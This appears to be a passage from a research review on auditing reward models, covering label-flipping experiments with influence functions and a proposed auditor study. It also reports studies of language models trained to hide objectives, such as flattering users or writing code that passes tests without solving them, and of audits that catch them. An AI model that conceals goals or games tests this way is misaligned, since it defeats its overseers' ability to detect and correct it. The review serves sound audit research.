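*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested influence functions on an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3. The researchers trained the model on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpfulness. To imitate labellers who like long answers, they labelled the longer answer as the winner in a random fifth of the comparisons. This reversed 6.56 percent of all labels, since the longer answer had often won already. In a second experiment, they reversed 4.17 percent of the labels to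 favour more sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily.

Min and colleagues estimated changes in f, the model's loss on a separate set of trusted comparisons. A training comparison with a large positive influence makes the model worse at predicting the trusted ones, so it is suspicious. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen reversed comparison looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unreversed one. Guessing would give 0.5.

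| Method | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| The reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Distance to nearest trusted comparisons | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The last row is especially relevant to prototypes because its method, like case-based explanations, relies on similarity between embeddings. The method did hardly better than guessing, even though the researchers chose the network layer and number of neighbours that worked best. Comparisons with reversed labels seem to resemble the trusted comparisons about as much as other comparisons do.

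At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions also found 5.3 percent more of the reversed comparisons than GPT-4o did for length, and 14.8 percent more for sycophancy. But to catch 80 percent of the labels reversed in favour of length, a developer would also have to flag 33.6 percent of the comparisons whose labels were not reversed. Only about one in seven of the roughly 5,500 flagged comparisons would have a reversed label.

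Some of those false alarms may be real errors, because the original labels weren't perfect. Min and colleagues repeated the analysis without reversing any labels. Four people, two of them authors, then judged the 100 most suspicious comparisons and 100 random ones without knowing the original labels. They disagreed with the original label in 47 of the suspicious comparisons and 13 of the random ones. When the trusted comparisons were chosen to expose sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. Well-chosen training examples can therefore lead people to faults in preference data that nobody planted. But the four judges only decided which answer was better, and did not have to work out what the reward model had learned.

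### Did the method have to know the bias?

The method's best results depended on someone already suspecting the flaw. To find the bias towards length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 trusted comparisons in which the shorter answer was better. To find sycophancy, they used 171 in which the less sycophantic answer was better. As few as 50 comparisons gave good results, but someone still had to decide what they should contain.

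The researchers also tried sets that were not designed to expose the bias. A mixed set, in which sometimes the longer and sometimes the shorter answer was better, did less well but could still detect reversed labels. When the trusted comparisons came from a different collection, HelpSteer2, the result for length fell from 0.800 to 0.620, even though the shorter answer was better in all of them. The mixed set comes closest to a search for an unknown flaw, and its result gives some support to the idea that influence functions can help even if nobody names the bias first.

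A trusted set in which the longer answer was always better gave 0.202, much worse than guessing. The reversed comparisons looked helpful, because training on them helped the model predict the trusted ones, and correctly labelled comparisons looked suspicious. This is a serious problem for an audit, because if the auditors share the labellers' preference for long answers, their trusted comparisons may also favour length, and the method would steer them away from the flaw.

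Min and colleagues also tested a way to guide non-expert labellers, using simulated labellers. "Alice", the expert, and "Bob", the non-expert, each scored answers by a weighted sum of ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Bob's weights were worse, and at first he agreed with Alice on about 73 percent of comparisons. Bob labelled 8,218 comparisons to train a reward model, and Alice labelled 432 to check it. The researchers used influence functions to split Bob's comparisons into helpful and harmful ones, and an algorithm then chose new weights for Bob that separated the two groups. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percent, while versions of the method based on distances between embeddings lowered it.

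A real labeller would not read thousands of influence scores and recalculate a set of weights. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people would be more likely to look at a few of the most and least helpful comparisons. They also assumed that Alice and Bob would give every answer the same rating for correctness, although non-experts often can't tell whether an answer is correct. The simulation shows that the influence scores contain information about what Bob should change, but it doesn't show that he would find it.

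### Discoveries made without prototypes

Other methods look for flaws without starting from a list of suspected ones. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a program that searches labelled texts for features that predict the labels. On RewardBench 2, it found that formatting and length predicted which answers people had rejected in one part of the test. In the safety part, apologetic refusals were by far the strongest predictor. In the mathematics part, an instructive opening predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did. Researchers had already described most of these patterns. They are also patterns in the data, and this part of the study did not check whether any reward model had learned them.

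*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) directly measured biases in five high-quality reward models. It found that the models still had known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. It also found new problems, including a bias toward the style of particular language models and a sensitivity to the order of answers. Systematic measurement can therefore find flaws that earlier work missed, so prototypes would be worth the extra effort only if they revealed flaws that such measurement does not.

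### Audits with a planted secret

People with good tools can uncover a hidden flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had several tools, so their success does not show what training examples or any other single tool contributed. They were also auditing a language model, which they could question, whereas a reward model only returns scores.

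An audit by human teams is expensive, and the same people can't repeat it once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

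The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied text openings for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58.0 percent. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. None of the 13 set-ups included prototypes or training examples.

Their findings show that a tool can display the right evidence without helping the auditor. One model secretly cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. Some tools also distracted the agent. When it could read summaries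 of conversations that another program had selected as worrying, it questioned the model about a third as often as otherwise, and it often pursued unproductive ideas from the summaries. Prototypes could likewise distract a human auditor, or show the right evidence without leading them to the right hypothesis.

Sheshadri and colleagues could not measure how often a tool causes false alarms, because every model they tested had a hidden behaviour. An agent with ten guesses could also make nine wrong ones without penalty. Auditors of reward models, however, would have to decide whether anything is wrong at all.

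### A direct test

Two studies come close to the missing experiment. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people demonstrated better behaviour to correct the reward that a robot arm had learned. The study compared demonstrations given without help, after watching the robot act, and after an explanation of which features the robot had misunderstood. But the explanations named features instead of showing examples, and the study measured how much the demonstrations improved the reward, so people did not have to find the flaw themselves.

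The other study replaced the human auditor with a language model. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) trained one network on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. The language model had to identify whether the network it was judging had been trained with toxic comments. Showing it the five most important features inside the network raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, and showing only the most important one made no difference.

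A direct test would need reward models with readable prototypes, which would have to be built first. Half would be sound, and half would have a hidden flaw. Researchers could plant the flaws by reversing some training labels, as Min and colleagues did. They could then confirm each flaw as Adebayo and colleagues did, by adding the favoured feature to answers and measuring how often a worse answer then outscores a better one. The flaws should range from easy to see, such as a bias towards length, to hard to see, such as a bias towards one chatbot's style. The sound and flawed models should be about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, so that auditors can't identify the flawed ones just by their mistakes.

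Researchers would randomly assign auditors to four groups. Everyone would see the same new answers with their scores and have the same amount of time.

| Group | What auditors see in addition | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Nothing | How well people do without examples |
| Random examples | Random training answers and their scores | Whether any examples help |
| Prototypes | The model's prototypes and their scores | Whether it matters which examples people see |
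| Prototypes with contrasts | Prototypes, each with an edited version and its score | Whether people need to see what changes a score |

The group with random examples is essential. If researchers compared prototypes only with bare scores, they could credit prototypes with a benefit that any extra material would have provided. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Showing people similar reviews as explanations raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7.

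The contrasts could reveal a model's flaw to participants. If the researchers knew that a model favoured length and showed mainly pairs that differed in length, they would be testing whether people can confirm a flaw that someone else had found. The pairs should therefore cover the same long list of attributes for every model, sound or flawed. The editing instructions published with *RewardExplainer*, which are to leave mistakes alone and return nothing if no small edit is suitable, are a useful starting point. The fourth group would also see more scored answers than the third, so it should have fewer prototypes to make the totals equal.

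Each auditor would say whether the model is flawed, describe the flaw and state a confidence between 50 and 100 percent. Flagging a flawed model counts as a hit, and flagging a sound one counts as a false alarm. The descriptions are needed because an auditor might flag a flawed model for the wrong reason. A supposedly sound model may also have real flaws that nobody planted, as the five models that Fein and colleagues tested did. The researchers should therefore test the auditor's description with edited answers before counting a false alarm.

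The researchers could pay auditors a bonus that shrinks with the squared error of their stated confidence, so that auditors do best on average by stating what they really believe. An auditor who is wrong would lose 81 percent of the bonus after stating 90 percent confidence, but only 36 percent after stating 60 percent. If prototypes raised confidence more than accuracy, the average bonus could fall even if the number of hits stayed the same.

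Guo and colleagues recommend first testing a few people without explanations to see how much room there is for improvement. If nearly everyone finds a flaw from the scores alone, prototypes can't help, and if hardly anyone can find it with any display, the experiment won't show whether prototypes help. If about half the people find it without prototypes, that share could rise or fall when prototypes are added.

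### How many auditors the test needs

Suppose the hit rate is 50 percent with scores only, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 65 percent with prototypes. They accept a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.842 on the standard bell curve. If each person judges one flawed model, the number of people needed in each group is

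n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.65 and p is their average, 0.575. The first term in the brackets is 1.96 × 0.699 = 1.370, and the second is 0.842 × 0.691 = 0.582. Their sum squared is 3.81. Dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives 169.3, so each group needs about 170 people.

That number covers only the hits. If another 170 people in each group judged a sound model, the researchers could measure false alarms about as precisely, but they would need 1,360 people across the four groups. Auditors could instead judge several models each, but one person's judgements tend to be alike because some people are more suspicious than others. If each person judged four flawed models, with a correlation of 0.2 between their judgements, the researchers would need 1.6 times as many judgements but only about 68 people per group.

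Small studies can easily miss an effect of this size. HIVE used 50 people per group in each of its studies. With groups of that size and one judgement per person, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise only if the hit rate reached about 77 percent. Detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent would require about 1,565 people per group. Even the 15-point rise may be optimistic, since Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions that found no significant improvement from explanations.
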